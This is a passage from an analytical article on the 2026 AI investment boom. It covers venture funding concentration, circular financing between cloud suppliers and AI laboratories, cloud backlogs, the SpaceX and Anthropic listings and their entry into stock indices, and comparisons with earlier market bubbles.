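At the pace of the first half, non-AI companies would raise about $114bn in 2026, slightly more than in 2025. Their funding had already fallen by more than half between 2021 and 2023. AI funding also fell over that period, by 42%, so a shift of money to AI does not fully explain the drop. Relabelling makes the later non-AI figures look worse than they are, because a payments company that adds an AI product can be counted as an AI company without changing its business much.

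Small deals show the same pattern. According to PitchBook, the share of money going to deals under $100m fell from 43.8% in 2024 to 12.5% in the first half of 2026. But these deals were worth $94bn in 2024, $106bn in 2025 and $51bn in the first half of 2026, so they are on course for about the same annual total as in the previous two years.

Funding trends vary between industries. Seattle-area start-ups raised a record $3.5bn in the third quarter while the national total fell, with large rounds for the rocket maker Stoke Space and the fusion company Helion. Defence start-ups in NATO and allied countries raised $27.1bn in 2026 up to October, 1.9 times their total for the whole of 2025, according to figures from the data company Dealroom cited by Huxiu. Some of that is also AI funding, since PitchBook tags the weapons maker Anduril as an AI company. In cybersecurity, the number of seed deals,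 which are a company's earliest fundraisings, fell for a second straight quarter. More than a third of that quarter's seed deals were for AI security companies (Zorz, 2026, *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*).

Founders outside AI also get worse terms. In 2026 the median US AI company raising a Series A, usually the first large round after seed funding, was valued at $83m before the investment, against $44m for other companies. At those valuations, an AI company raising $20m would give up 19% of its shares, while a company outside AI would give up 31%. In rounds from Series D onwards, the median AI company was valued at more than six times as much as the median company outside AI.

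Funding totals leave out companies that have raised nothing for years, which may be in the worst position. Shares in US start-ups that last raised money in 2021 trade between private investors at a 59.1% discount, according to *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026).

### Concentration among venture funds

The money that venture firms raise from their own investors has also gone to fewer firms. PitchBook and NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q1 2026* (2026) reports that five firms took 73.1% of new commitments to US venture funds in the first quarter of 2026. The next ten took 15.4%, and all the rest took 11.5%.

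Figures for a single quarter exaggerate how concentrated fundraising is. PitchBook counts a fund only when it finishes raising money and credits the full amount to that date, so a firm that spent a year raising $10bn appears to have raised it all in one quarter. Fundraising was still extremely concentrated over the whole first half, when three firms, Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Thrive Capital, raised $34.8bn of the $72.4bn total, or 48.1%. Investors have also become less willing to back new firms, with 53 first-time funds raising $3.4bn in the half-year, compared with 146 raising $11.4bn in 2025.

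AI is one cause, because large firms need large funds to buy a meaningful stake in an AI laboratory. PitchBook and NVCA also point out that venture funds have returned little cash to their investors in recent years, so those investors have less to commit and give it to firms they already know. The shortage of cash would have hurt new firms even without an AI boom.

### Corporate money, staged payments and computing credits

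US venture funds raised $72.4bn in the first half of 2026, less than a fifth of the $412.7bn that start-ups received. Funds were also investing money they had raised in earlier years, but investors from outside the venture industry, including companies, hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds, took part in deals worth $379.4bn. Corporate investors took part in only 21.1% of deals, the lowest share in a decade, but those deals made up 82.6% of the money invested where PitchBook knows who the investors were. For US AI deals the share was 87.9%, according to a July 2026 PitchBook note that Huxiu cites.

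PitchBook bases these percentages on the full value of every deal in which a corporate investor took part, not on the amount that investor paid. If a company puts $500m into a $10bn round and venture funds supply the rest, the whole $10bn counts towards the corporate figure. It also counts towards the hedge fund figure if a hedge fund joined the round. The data therefore support the claim that almost all large AI rounds involve a corporate investor, but not that corporations supplied 88% of the money.

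Investors may also pay in stages, known as tranches, sometimes only after the start-up meets a target. PitchBook and NVCA note that $15bn of Anthropic's $65bn round had been committed earlier, so the headline figure overstated the new money. Huxiu describes tranches of $10bn from Google and $5bn from Amazon in the same round, which are probably the same $15bn.

Without it, AI's share of US funding in the first half would still be 86%. Larger delays would matter more. If half of OpenAI's $122bn arrived after the first quarter, AI's share of worldwide funding in that quarter would be 76% instead of 81%, and a later quarter's share would rise.

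Cloud companies can also buy shares in a start-up with computing credits, which the start-up spends on the investor's servers. Suppose a cloud company buys $1bn of shares with credits that cost it $600m to honour. The start-up gets computing it would otherwise have had to buy for $1bn, so its founders can reasonably announce a $1bn round. But it can't pay salaries with the credits, and the investor has given up only $600m. PitchBook's published rules don't explain how to value such a payment, and its totals don't show credits separately, so the amount could be small or large. Huxiu reports that cash investments can be circular financing too, since cloud companies use them to secure long contracts for their services.

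Debt is a smaller measurement problem because PitchBook keeps pure loans out of its venture totals. It separately counted $64.7bn of loans to US venture-backed companies in the first half of 2026. Deals that mix shares and debt appear in both the loan and venture totals, so adding the two would count some money twice.

### Whether a $122bn round is venture capital

OpenAI's round in the first quarter was larger than all US venture funding in 2016 or in 2017. It was also larger than the total US venture funds raised in the first half of 2026. GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records* also singles out the round for its size relative to whole quarters of venture investment.

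Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan, in a commentary published with PitchBook's second-quarter data, argues that large bets on the leading AI laboratories increasingly resemble "private infrastructure finance". Investors commit very large sums, wait a long time and care about access to computing power. A traditional venture fund spreads its money over dozens of young companies, expects most to fail and hopes that one or two will repay the whole fund. On this view, investing $122bn in OpenAI is more like financing a power station than backing a small start-up. Waymo fits the traditional venture model even less well, because Alphabet is its majority owner.

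PitchBook counts these rounds because its definition depends on what investors buy, which is new shares in a private company, regardless of the size of the cheque or the use of the money. There is a good case for this, because OpenAI's shareholders depend on the company becoming worth much more for their profit and, unlike lenders to a data centre, have no lease or building to fall back on if the business fails. Chambless also describes venture firms themselves as taking these concentrated positions, so leaving out the largest rounds would hide the risk that some venture funds are running. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for about a third of the $5.3tn that PitchBook puts on all US start-ups worth at least $1bn.

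The full total, though, is nearly useless for judging whether a new company can raise money. A software start-up looking for $5m does not compete with OpenAI for the same money, so a large OpenAI round can raise the total without improving the start-up's chances. The number of deals and the amount raised in deals under $100m are better guides.

Analysts who leave the giant rounds out of one year's figure should leave them out of every year they compare. Without the four companies, AI took 64% of US venture funding in the first half of 2026, slightly less than its 65% in 2025. But the 2025 figure includes large rounds for some of the same companies, among them Anthropic's $13bn and xAI's $5.3bn in the third quarter alone, so the two percentages don't show that AI's share has stopped growing.

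## Tracing the same companies across all three markets

SpaceX raised money in all three markets in the first half of 2026. xAI, the AI laboratory it owns, raised $20bn of venture funding in the first quarter. On 12 June SpaceX listed on Nasdaq, raising about $75bn at a valuation of nearly $1.77tn, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX is being fast-tracked into major stock indexes* (2026). It sold $25bn of bonds the same month. Neuberger Berman estimates that SpaceX had about $101bn of cash in June, almost exactly the amount raised by the listing and the bond sale.

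A company can raise money in one market and spend it in a way that increases AI's share of another. AI companies' shares of the venture, stock and bond markets are therefore not three separate pieces of evidence that demand for AI is growing.

### Following one investment

Suppose a cloud company pays $10bn for new shares in an AI laboratory, and the laboratory signs a five-year, $50bn contract for the cloud company's computing power. The laboratory spends the $10bn on computing in the first year. The cloud company keeps $3bn of that as profit. Investors expect this profit to last, so they value it at 25 times the yearly amount. The cloud company sells $15bn of bonds to build the data centres.

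| Step | Amount | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company buys shares in the laboratory | $10bn | Venture funding |
| Laboratory signs the cloud contract | $50bn | Cloud company's contracted future revenue, but none of the three markets |
| Laboratory pays for the first year | $10bn | Cloud company's revenue |
| Investors value the extra profit | $75bn | Cloud company's market capitalisation |
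| Cloud company sells bonds | $15bn | Investment-grade issuance, and outstanding debt until repayment |

AI's totals rise by $10bn in venture funding, $75bn in the stock market and $15bn in bonds. Only the bond buyers' $15bn came from outside these companies, because the cloud company's $10bn came back to it as revenue. If about $11bn of the bond money is then spent on chips and other equipment, the suppliers' revenue and share prices rise too.

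The data providers are all correct, since the laboratory did sell shares and the cloud company did borrow. But it would be a mistake to add the three amounts together, or to treat the venture round as independent confirmation of what the share price implies.

### Investments that come back as orders

Microsoft has the oldest arrangement of this kind, having committed about $13bn to OpenAI over several years. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135bn, and that OpenAI would buy another $250bn of its cloud services.

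Amazon's $50bn investment in OpenAI is larger relative to what OpenAI promised in return. Parekh's *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs* quotes reporting by The Information that OpenAI added $100bn to its AWS cloud contract in the first quarter of 2026. In April Amazon also agreed to rent servers to Anthropic for $100bn over ten years. Amazon had committed $8bn to Anthropic by the end of 2024 and put in another $5bn in 2026.

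| Supplier and laboratory | Supplier's investment | Laboratory's commitment | Investment as a share of the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About $13bn | $250bn, agreed in October 2025 | 5% |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $13bn | $100bn, agreed in April 2026 | 13% |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $50bn | $100bn, added in early 2026 | 50% |

The last column shows how much of a laboratory's bills from a supplier would be covered by that supplier's investment in it. The measure is rough because a laboratory can spend the investment on salaries or on another supplier's cloud, and OpenAI and Anthropic both buy from several suppliers.

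Alphabet invested $10bn in Anthropic in 2026 and sells it computing power. In late 2025, Anthropic projected that it would pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft a total of about $200bn.

The money Nvidia invests in OpenAI takes a longer route back. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100bn in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. OpenAI's fundraising total includes $30bn from Nvidia, so the $100bn figure is a poor guide to what Nvidia has paid for shares. OpenAI rents much of its computing power from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, which buy the chips. Some of Nvidia's money therefore returns to it through those companies, which an analyst who looked only at Nvidia's direct customers would miss.

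### How much contracted revenue comes from two laboratories

Companies report the value of signed contracts for services they have not yet delivered, known as remaining performance obligations or the backlog. In autumn 2025, the backlogs of Microsoft, Oracle, AWS and Google Cloud added up to $1.2tn, based on figures from S&P Global (2025). By February 2026 the total had passed $1.6tn, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Telecomlive's *Two of the biggest cash-burning AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that it then reached about $2tn, and that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for roughly half.

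| Company | Backlog | Date | Share from the laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $625bn | February 2026 | 45% from OpenAI |
| Amazon (AWS) | $464bn, including the April deal with Anthropic | April 2026 | About half from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Oracle | $638bn | June 2026 | About 47% from OpenAI, if its contract is still $300bn |
| Alphabet (Google Cloud) | Roughly $360bn to $460bn | Spring 2026 | Probably between a third and a half |

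Alphabet's row is an estimate, made by subtracting the other three companies' figures at about that time from the $2tn total and from the laboratories' half of it. The Oracle figure comes from AESOP Academy (2026), which also reports that the backlog grew by $85bn in one quarter. OpenAI's $300bn would have been 54% of Oracle's backlog before that increase. Oracle therefore became less dependent on OpenAI by signing other customers, although its $638bn backlog is still more than nine times its yearly revenue.

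These percentages go out of date quickly. AIgazine reported that Jefferies, an investment bank, estimated OpenAI made up 58% of Oracle's backlog, 39% of Microsoft's and 16% of Amazon's, and it presented Amazon as the safer company for that reason. OpenAI's additional $100bn then raised its share of Amazon's backlog to between 36% and 38%. The 39% for Microsoft also looks too low. It matches OpenAI's new $250bn contract divided by the sum of that contract and Microsoft's previous backlog of $392bn, which would leave OpenAI's earlier commitments out of its share.

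The companies also measure backlog differently. Amazon's figure covers only AWS, while Microsoft's covers all its commercial contracts, including office software, so OpenAI's share of Microsoft's cloud contracts alone must be above 45%.

MZ (2026), who spent nine years at Microsoft signing large cloud contracts, disputes the claim that two laboratories now drive the growth of the whole cloud industry, finding it implausible that two customers could distort a business of that size. Microsoft's figures partly support this view. Its backlog grew from $298bn to $625bn in a year. Without OpenAI, the later figure was about $344bn, so contracts with everyone else grew by at least 15%, and by more if the earlier total already included OpenAI. That is healthy growth, but the total backlog more than doubled. Both sides can be right, because a backlog covers revenue over many future years, and the laboratories'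 share of it can differ from their share of what cloud companies earn today.

Large contracts also make backlog growth uneven. According to Rallies' *Oracle’s $523B RPO and Microsoft’s 99% RPO surge heighten cloud competition*, Microsoft's backlog was $627bn at its next report. That was barely higher than three months before. AWS's backlog grew by about $120bn over the same quarter, and OpenAI accounted for more than 80% of the increase.

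### How stakes in laboratories enter reported profits

A listed company that owns part of a private AI lab may have to report a profit when the lab's value rises, even if it sells none of its shares. This usually happens after a new funding round, which sets a price for the shares. Suppose a cloud company bought shares for $10bn, and other investors later pay twice as much per share. The cloud company can then report a $10bn gain, which is not part of its operating profit but counts towards net income.

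This effect can be large. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon's net income of $21.2bn included a pre-tax gain of $9.5bn on its investment in Anthropic. Microsoft accounted for OpenAI differently, recording a share of its profits and losses because Microsoft had significant influence over the company. OpenAI's losses cut Microsoft's net income by $3.1bn in the same quarter. In the next quarter, Microsoft recorded a gain from OpenAI's reorganisation and reported net income of $38.5bn, or $30.9bn without the effect of OpenAI.

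Venture investors can raise the profits of S&P 500 companies in this way. Comparing Amazon's share price with its earnings is more informative without the Anthropic gain, because Amazon can't expect to earn it every year and received no cash from it.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 makes such profits more volatile, because a listed share has a new price every day. Its shares rose by nearly 50% in six trading sessions to close at $121.04 on 3 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). An investor with 500m shares would have gained about $20bn. If the shares fell back to their earlier price before the quarter ended, none of that gain would appear in the investor's accounts.

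### Vendor finance or self-made demand

Suppliers have long helped customers pay for their products. Makers of aircraft and farm machinery, for example, lend to buyers who will earn the money back by using the product. On this reading, Amazon and Nvidia are doing the same for AI laboratories. People and businesses want to use the models, but the laboratories need computing power before those users have paid for it, and the supplier's investment gets the data centre built a year or two sooner. A supplier also knows more about its customer than an outside lender does, and if it takes shares instead of interest, it receives part of the gain when the customer succeeds.

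The same payments can also be interpreted in a more worrying way. If a laboratory can afford a contract only because its supplier has invested in it, the supplier's revenue from that contract reflects how much the supplier itself is willing to spend. Higher revenue raises the supplier's share price, which makes it easier for the supplier to invest again, and that investment returns as more revenue. This cycle could continue for some time even if the laboratory gained no new customers.

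Amazon and Nvidia, both suppliers to OpenAI, bought $80bn of the roughly $170bn in shares it has sold, which is close to half. But OpenAI has promised to pay its suppliers about $1.15tn. The $80bn would cover 7% of that, so suppliers' money can't be paying for most of the planned demand. All of OpenAI's fundraising so far would cover 15%. The rest has to come from OpenAI's customers, or from investors and lenders who have not yet committed it.

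So the backlogs are mostly not circular in the strict sense, and the larger uncertainty is whether the laboratories will be able to pay. Circular financing matters more in the early years of a contract, when a supplier's investment can fund much of the laboratory's spending. Amazon's $50bn investment would cover half of OpenAI's additional commitment to AWS, so the first years of revenue from that contract are weak evidence of outside demand.

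Some newer contracts move the risk back to the customer. AESOP Academy reports that in most of Oracle's large AI contracts, customers pay for chips in advance or bring their own. This reduces how much Oracle has to borrow and how much it would lose if a customer left. Oracle still planned net capital expenditure of about $70bn in the year to May 2027, funded partly by about $40bn of new debt and shares. Contracts with AI laboratories are therefore a direct reason for Oracle, which is rated BBB, to sell more bonds.

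Anthropic also raised a record $81.3bn when it listed on the stock market, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). That is more than six times what Amazon had invested in it.

### From venture funding to the stock market

When a company goes public, it moves from the venture statistics to the stock market statistics. Anthropic raised $95bn in venture rounds in the first half of 2026, but the $81.3bn from its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, doesn't count as venture funding. Without Anthropic, AI's share of US venture funding in that half-year would have been 82% instead of 86%. If that share falls in 2027, it may be partly because AI companies have gone public.

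Estimates of a newly listed company's value depend on which shares are counted. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and they opened at $111.50 on 19 November, which briefly valued it at more than $2tn, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. Two weeks later the price was higher, at $121.04, but MarketWatch gave a market capitalisation of $1.58tn. The first valuation implies about 18bn shares and the second about 13bn. The larger count probably includes employees' options and other shares that don't yet exist or aren't listed.

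In June, Lipschultz and Hajric (2026) reported in *SpaceX and other mega IPOs may wait years* that OpenAI was also considering a listing as early as 2026.

Index funds buy a new company only when it joins their index, and several index providers rewrote their entry rules in 2026 with these companies in mind. Entry depends on how long the shares have traded and on the float, the shares available to trade. SpaceX's float was very small, as the shares it sold were worth about 4% of the whole company or, by Randewich's figure, around 7% of its listed shares.

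| Index | Earliest entry for a very large company | Float rule |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 12 months after listing | At least 10% |
| S&P Total Market Index | Five business days after the provider announces it | At least 10%, or a float that is large in dollars |
| Nasdaq-100 | Normally 15 trading days after listing | No minimum, but a limit on the weight |
| Russell US indices | Five trading days after listing | At least 5% |
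| MSCI indices | 10 trading days after listing | SpaceX qualified with about 7% |

The S&P 500 has the strictest rules. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) considered cutting the wait for newly listed companies to six months and exempting the largest companies from the float and profit tests, but kept its existing rules. A company must have made a net profit in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined. SpaceX lost $4.94bn in 2025. Analysts at the research firm Evercore ISI don't expect it to make a yearly profit until 2027, so it might not enter before 2028. Anthropic can't enter before November 2027.

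Howard Silverblatt, a former S&P analyst, told Lipschultz and Hajric that the profit test is the hardest rule to defend, because some companies with profitable products spend more on research than they earn. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, favors the waiting period, because so much money tracks the index and so few of the new shares trade.

Other providers gave more weight to covering the whole market. FTSE Russell, which runs the Russell indices, consulted investors, who broadly favoured faster entry. The financial adviser Mercer Advisors' *Why are some index providers fast-tracking these IPOs while others aren't?* adds that different entry dates spread out the buying, but SpaceX's dates were too close together to do this well. It joined the Russell indices after the close on Friday 26 June and the MSCI indices on Monday 29 June, according to Asianet Newsable,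 so funds following either had reason to buy at almost the same moment. The asset manager William Blair explains that FTSE Russell had delayed the entry to fit its regular June review. Funds with $5.79tn follow MSCI's indices alone, according to Traders Union's *MSCI confirms early inclusion rules, opening path for SpaceX index entry*.

### What index funds must buy

Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large non-financial companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, on 21 December 2026. Under the rules that Nasdaq (2026) introduced on 1 May, a newly listed company qualifies for fast entry if its market capitalisation on its seventh trading day would place it among the index's 40 largest. Anthropic's seventh trading day was 30 November, the last day it could qualify for the annual December review. If it had listed one day later, it would have had to wait until at least five trading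 days after that review.

The Nasdaq-100 weights companies by the value of all their listed shares, but for a company with a small float it counts no more than three times the value of the float. Nasdaq gives the example of an imaginary company worth $1tn with a float of $60bn. The index would count it as $180bn, or about 1% of the index in March 2026. If funds tracking the index held $600bn, they would have to buy $6bn of the shares, a tenth of the float. For a company with most of its shares in public hands, the same funds would need only about 3% of the float.

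The same steps give a rough figure for Anthropic:

1. Anthropic raised $81.3bn at $83 a share, so it sold about 980m shares.
2. At the closing price of $121.04 on 3 December, those shares were worth about $119bn, or 7.5% of the company.
3. Three times $119bn is $356bn, far below the full $1.58tn, so the index counts Anthropic as $356bn.
4. If $180bn gives a weight of 1%, then $356bn gives about 2%.
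5. Funds with $800bn would have to buy about $16bn of shares, or 13% of the float.

Published estimates are much lower. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) reports that more than $800bn follows the index but puts the purchases at about $6bn, including $4.5bn from the largest fund, Invesco QQQ. *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of $4.6bn. The rough calculation falls to $8bn with the $83 offer price and $600bn of funds, so older inputs could explain much of the gap. Nasdaq may also leave out some of the shares sold in the offering, because its float excludes shares held by strategic investors who are unlikely to trade. The 1% figure is also rounded and dates from March, and any rise in the other companies' value since then would reduce Anthropic's weight.

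The funds buy their Anthropic shares from existing shareholders, so none of this money goes to the company. They raise the cash mainly by selling a little of each of their other holdings in the index. Since many of those holdings are also AI companies, the funds' total exposure to AI rises by less than the size of the purchase.

Critics of fast entry object to the price funds may have to pay. Some investors who answered Nasdaq's consultation warned that a short wait could steer savers' money into unproven or overvalued shares. Members of the public similarly argued in a form letter, which the US markets regulator, the SEC, published as *Letter Type B*, that three months of trading are needed to establish a price. They were objecting to an earlier plan to count five times the float, which Nasdaq later cut to three times. Anthropic's first two weeks of trading support their point about timing,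 as the shares opened at $111.50, fell below $83 and then passed $120. But leaving out a company worth $1.58tn would give savers a less accurate picture of the market.

The S&P 500 matters more for savers because far more money follows it, roughly $24tn according to Bloomberg's *S&P Weighs Rule Changes That Would Speed SpaceX S&P 500 Entry* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that quick entry would have forced funds to buy only about $14bn of SpaceX, close to $9bn of Anthropic and a little over $8bn of OpenAI. The sums are small because the S&P 500 counts only the float, the shares available for public trading. Judging by these sums, managers who compare their results with the index but don't have to buy the stocks in it seem to hold about half of the $24tn.

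AI's weight in the S&P 500 would therefore rise slowly after these companies joined. If AI companies made up 45% of an index worth $65tn, adding SpaceX and Anthropic at the minimum float of 10% would raise that weight by about 0.3 percentage points. If all their shares could eventually trade, it would be nearly 48%, even if share prices didn't change.

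## Comparing the AI boom with earlier booms

AI companies made up about 49% of the S&P 500 in October 2026, a larger share of the US stock market than technology, media and telecom companies had at their peak around 2000. Only nineteenth-century railways had a larger share. This ranking depends on counting 41 companies as AI companies, and AI falls below four earlier booms if only ten are counted.

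A fair comparison uses the same measure and the same market for both booms, and dates each figure. It compares ten companies with ten companies, or a whole industry with a whole industry, and doesn't compare a share of the US market with a share of the world's. Dates matter because the historical figures are peaks, which nobody can identify until prices have fallen, while any figure for AI comes from one day in a boom that may or may not be over.

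### Hartnett's chart of past peaks

The best-known comparison is a chart by Bank of America strategist Michael Hartnett showing how much of the market each boom's leading companies made up at their height. The investment firm Goelzer's *Weekly Market Update* (2026) gives the numbers.

| Boom | Peak share | What the figure counts | Share of which market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, late 1800s | About 63% | A whole industry | US |
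| Utilities and industrial companies, early 1900s | About 36% | Whole industries | US |
| Nifty Fifty, early 1970s | About 40% | About 50 large growth companies | US |
| Japan, late 1980s | About 44% | A whole country's stock market | World |
| Technology, media and telecom, late 1990s | About 41% | Three whole sectors | US |
| "AI Big 10", June 2026 | About 39% | Ten companies | US |

The AI Big 10 are the Magnificent Seven plus Broadcom, AMD and Micron. Hartnett, quoted in Llewellyn-Smith's *Sell with both hands* (2026), comments that 39% is near the ceiling for past bubbles, excluding the railways. Bank of America also calculated in May 2026 that adding SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic would bring the group to 47% or 48%, according to Trustnet's *AI mega-IPOs could push US market concentration past every bubble*. In October, Bianco redrew the chart with the 41-company basket instead of Hartnett's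 ten companies, and found that the basket's 49% exceeded every peak except the railways'.

Bianco changed only the last bar, which represents AI. Its basket includes utilities and makers of capital equipment that sell to data centres, but the bar for 2000 leaves out equivalent companies, such as the builders and power suppliers that worked for telecom firms. Counting such companies would raise the figures for earlier booms too, but nobody has published by how much. How AI ranks against those booms therefore depends largely on which companies are counted.

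| AI basket | Share of the S&P 500 | Booms with a higher peak |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and hyperscalers only, first half of 2026 | 29% to 36% | All five, or all but utilities and industrial companies |
| AI Big 10, June 2026 | 39% | Railways, Japan, technology in 2000, Nifty Fifty |
| Goldman Sachs' AI-linked companies, April 2026 | 45% | Railways |
| Bianco's 41 companies, October 2026 | 49% | Railways |

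The November sell-off probably left Bianco's basket at 45% to 49%, which would not change its rank. At 45%, its lead over Japan would be one percentage point.

Japan's bar shows the country's share of a world index, so it doesn't belong on the same scale as the others. AI companies made up roughly a third of developed stock markets in November 2026 and a smaller share of the whole world's, well below Japan's 44%.

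Hartnett dates the railway peak to the 1880s, but Paul Marsh of London Business School gives the same 63% for 1900 (Ren and Reinicke, 2026, *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?*). By 1900, US railways had already been through the crashes of 1873 and 1893. They still dominated the market because few other industries had large listed companies, and they lost their share over the following decades as manufacturers, oil companies and utilities listed. A sector can therefore keep a very high share of the market after a crash and later lose it without another one.

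### How four earlier booms ended

The figures below are for share prices alone, without dividends or inflation.

| Boom and peak | Valuation near the peak | Main source of funds | Fall | Time to regain the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railways, 1873 | Too few records of profits for a reliable figure | Bonds, many of them sold in Europe | US shares, mostly railways, lost close to half by 1877 | About 7 years |
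| Nifty Fifty, January 1973 | About 40 times yearly earnings | The companies' own profits | S&P 500 lost 48% by October 1974 | 7½ years |
| Japan, December 1989 | About 60 times yearly earnings | Bank loans secured on land, and bonds convertible into shares | Nikkei 225 lost 82% by March 2009 | 34 years |
| Internet and telecom, March 2000 | More than 200 times yearly earnings for Cisco | New shares, venture funding and telecom bonds | Nasdaq Composite lost 78% by October 2002 | 15 years |

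The last row depends heavily on the choice of index. The S&P 500 lost 49% after March 2000 and regained its peak in 2007, in half the time the Nasdaq took, because more than half of its value was in other industries. Goelzer adds that the ten largest companies' share of the market fell by roughly half within five years.

The railway boom most resembles the AI boom of 2026 in its financing. Railways sold bonds to investors who lived far from the tracks and knew little about the companies. When a financial crisis in Europe led those investors to sell, the railways were still issuing more bonds than anyone wanted to buy. About a quarter of US railway companies went bankrupt. Liaquat Ahamed, a historian who has written a book on that crash, argues that private investors last funded new infrastructure on today's scale in the 1870s, and he is "genuinely frightened" by the resemblance (Ahamed 2026).

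The Nifty Fifty are a better guide to what can happen to shares in profitable companies. The group included IBM, Coca-Cola and McDonald's, which had little debt and kept growing for years, but investors had paid too much for them. Suppose a share costs 42 times earnings and the company doubles its earnings over five years, as its shareholders had hoped. If investors will then pay only 15 times earnings, the share price will have fallen 29%.

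Japan's boom was in land as well as shares, and banks had lent against both. Aldasoro and colleagues find that the rise in Japanese commercial property investment was more than five times as large, relative to the economy, as AI investment in mid-2025. That helps explain why Japan took 34 years to recover and the US took far less time after 2000. It also makes Japan's boom the weakest of the four parallels to the AI boom.

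### Valuations then and now

Prices in 2026 are lower relative to profits than they were in 2000, but high compared with almost any other year. At the start of 2026 Nvidia traded at less than 50 times its earnings of the previous 12 months, a quarter of Cisco's ratio in 2000, according to Ren and Reinicke. By July Nvidia's ratio had fallen further, to its 2019 level, because its earnings had risen and it had lost $1tn of market capitalisation during the year, according to *Overvalued, Bubble, or Revolution?* (2026).

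Broader measures are less reassuring. The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio divides the S&P 500 by its companies' average inflation-adjusted earnings over ten years, so that one unusual year doesn't distort it. At the start of 2026 it was higher than at any time except the early 2000s. The ratio overstates how expensive shares are when profits have grown quickly, because the average still includes the much lower profits of eight or nine years earlier. Ratios based on forecast profits, which avoid this problem, fell during the year to November 2026 as analysts raised their forecasts, but stayed above their long-run median, according to 樊's summary of the Federal Reserve's report. The expected extra return from shares over safe bonds was also near the low end of its historical range.

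A price-to-earnings ratio is a reliable measure of how expensive a share is only if the earnings last. Nvidia's earnings come mainly from other companies' capital expenditure, as Cisco's did in 2000. Cisco's earnings fell when telecom companies cut their equipment purchases in 2001, so even its extreme ratio in 2000 had understated how expensive its shares were.

Hartnett has also compared ten stock-market bubbles since 1900, which lasted just over two and a half years on average and gained an average of 244% from trough to peak. Ren and Reinicke compare this with the S&P 500's 79% gain since the end of 2022, which understates the AI rally because the index includes hundreds of companies outside AI. The 42 AI companies on Cembalest's list gained 190% in about three years, much closer to the bubble average. The bubbles and their start and end dates were chosen in hindsight, so their average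 can't show how often a rally of this size ends badly.

### Telecom bonds and internet start-ups

Telecom companies owed about $1tn when their boom ended. Twenty-three of them went bankrupt, and roughly one in ten of the world's high-yield borrowers defaulted in 2001. WorldCom, the largest failure, had sold nearly $12bn of investment-grade bonds in May 2001. In July 2002, after an accounting fraud came to light, it filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history.

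The $1tn of telecom debt looks close to the $1.1tn of public debt that the Federal Reserve ties to advanced computing, but the US economy is about three times as large as it was in 2001, so the same sum is about a third as large relative to the economy. The telecom total also counts everything the companies owed, including the old debts of long-established telephone companies. J.P. Morgan's $1.2tn is more comparable because it also counts debt by borrower rather than by purpose, though it leaves out weaker borrowers.

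AI accounts for 31% of new investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies in 2026. No published figure for telecom sorts the debt by purpose, so showing that AI has passed telecom's share of the bond market would require new research on bonds from 1998 to 2001. Borrower quality is easier to compare. Many telecom borrowers were new companies that had never made a profit, whereas Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are rated AA- or better. CoreWeave, with its high-yield bonds, looks more like the telecom borrowers.

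AI's share of venture funding in 2025 was about the same as the internet's at its height. Internet-related start-ups received between half and two thirds of US venture funding in 1999, and a larger share in 2000, according to counts made at the time. These shares are rough, because "internet-related" was as loose a label as "AI" is now and could include software firms and makers of network equipment. AI's share was 65% in 2025 and 86% in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook. Without the four largest fundraisers, the 2026 figure was 64%.

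Venture funding is far more concentrated than it was in 2000. Thousands of US start-ups raised just over $100bn between them that year, less than OpenAI raised in a single round in early 2026. After adjusting for inflation, the 2000 total is almost $200bn, and the OpenAI round equals about 60% of it. US venture funding fell to about $20bn in 2002 and didn't pass its 2000 total until well into the 2010s. Most AI start-ups depend on raising new money every year or so, as internet start-ups did.

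### Investment as a share of the economy

Measuring investment as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, allows comparisons across 150 years. Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft gives yearly averages for earlier US booms, and the September 2026 version raises the projection for AI.

| Boom | Period | Average yearly investment, share of US GDP |
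|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865 to 1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905 to 1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956 to 1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecom and fibre | 1996 to 2003 | 0.8% |
| AI, as projected in March 2026 | 2025 to 2032 | 2.8% |
| AI, as projected in September 2026 | 2025 to 2032 | 3.6% |

The AI rows are projections of spending that has mostly not happened. The March figure is based on the US adding 200 gigawatts of data centres at about $41bn per gigawatt, or $8.2tn over eight years. In September Van Nieuwerburgh lowered the capacity finished by 2032 to 183 gigawatts, which would cost about $7.5tn at the same price. He then added early spending on projects that finish after 2032 and arrived at $10.3tn.

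If developers build two thirds of what they plan, AI investment will average about the same share of GDP as railway investment did. If they build half, it will average 1.8% of GDP, slightly more than highway investment did. The telecom and railway averages include years when investment collapsed, while the AI projection includes no such years. A 1999 projection of telecom investment through 2003 that left out the collapse would have been far too high.

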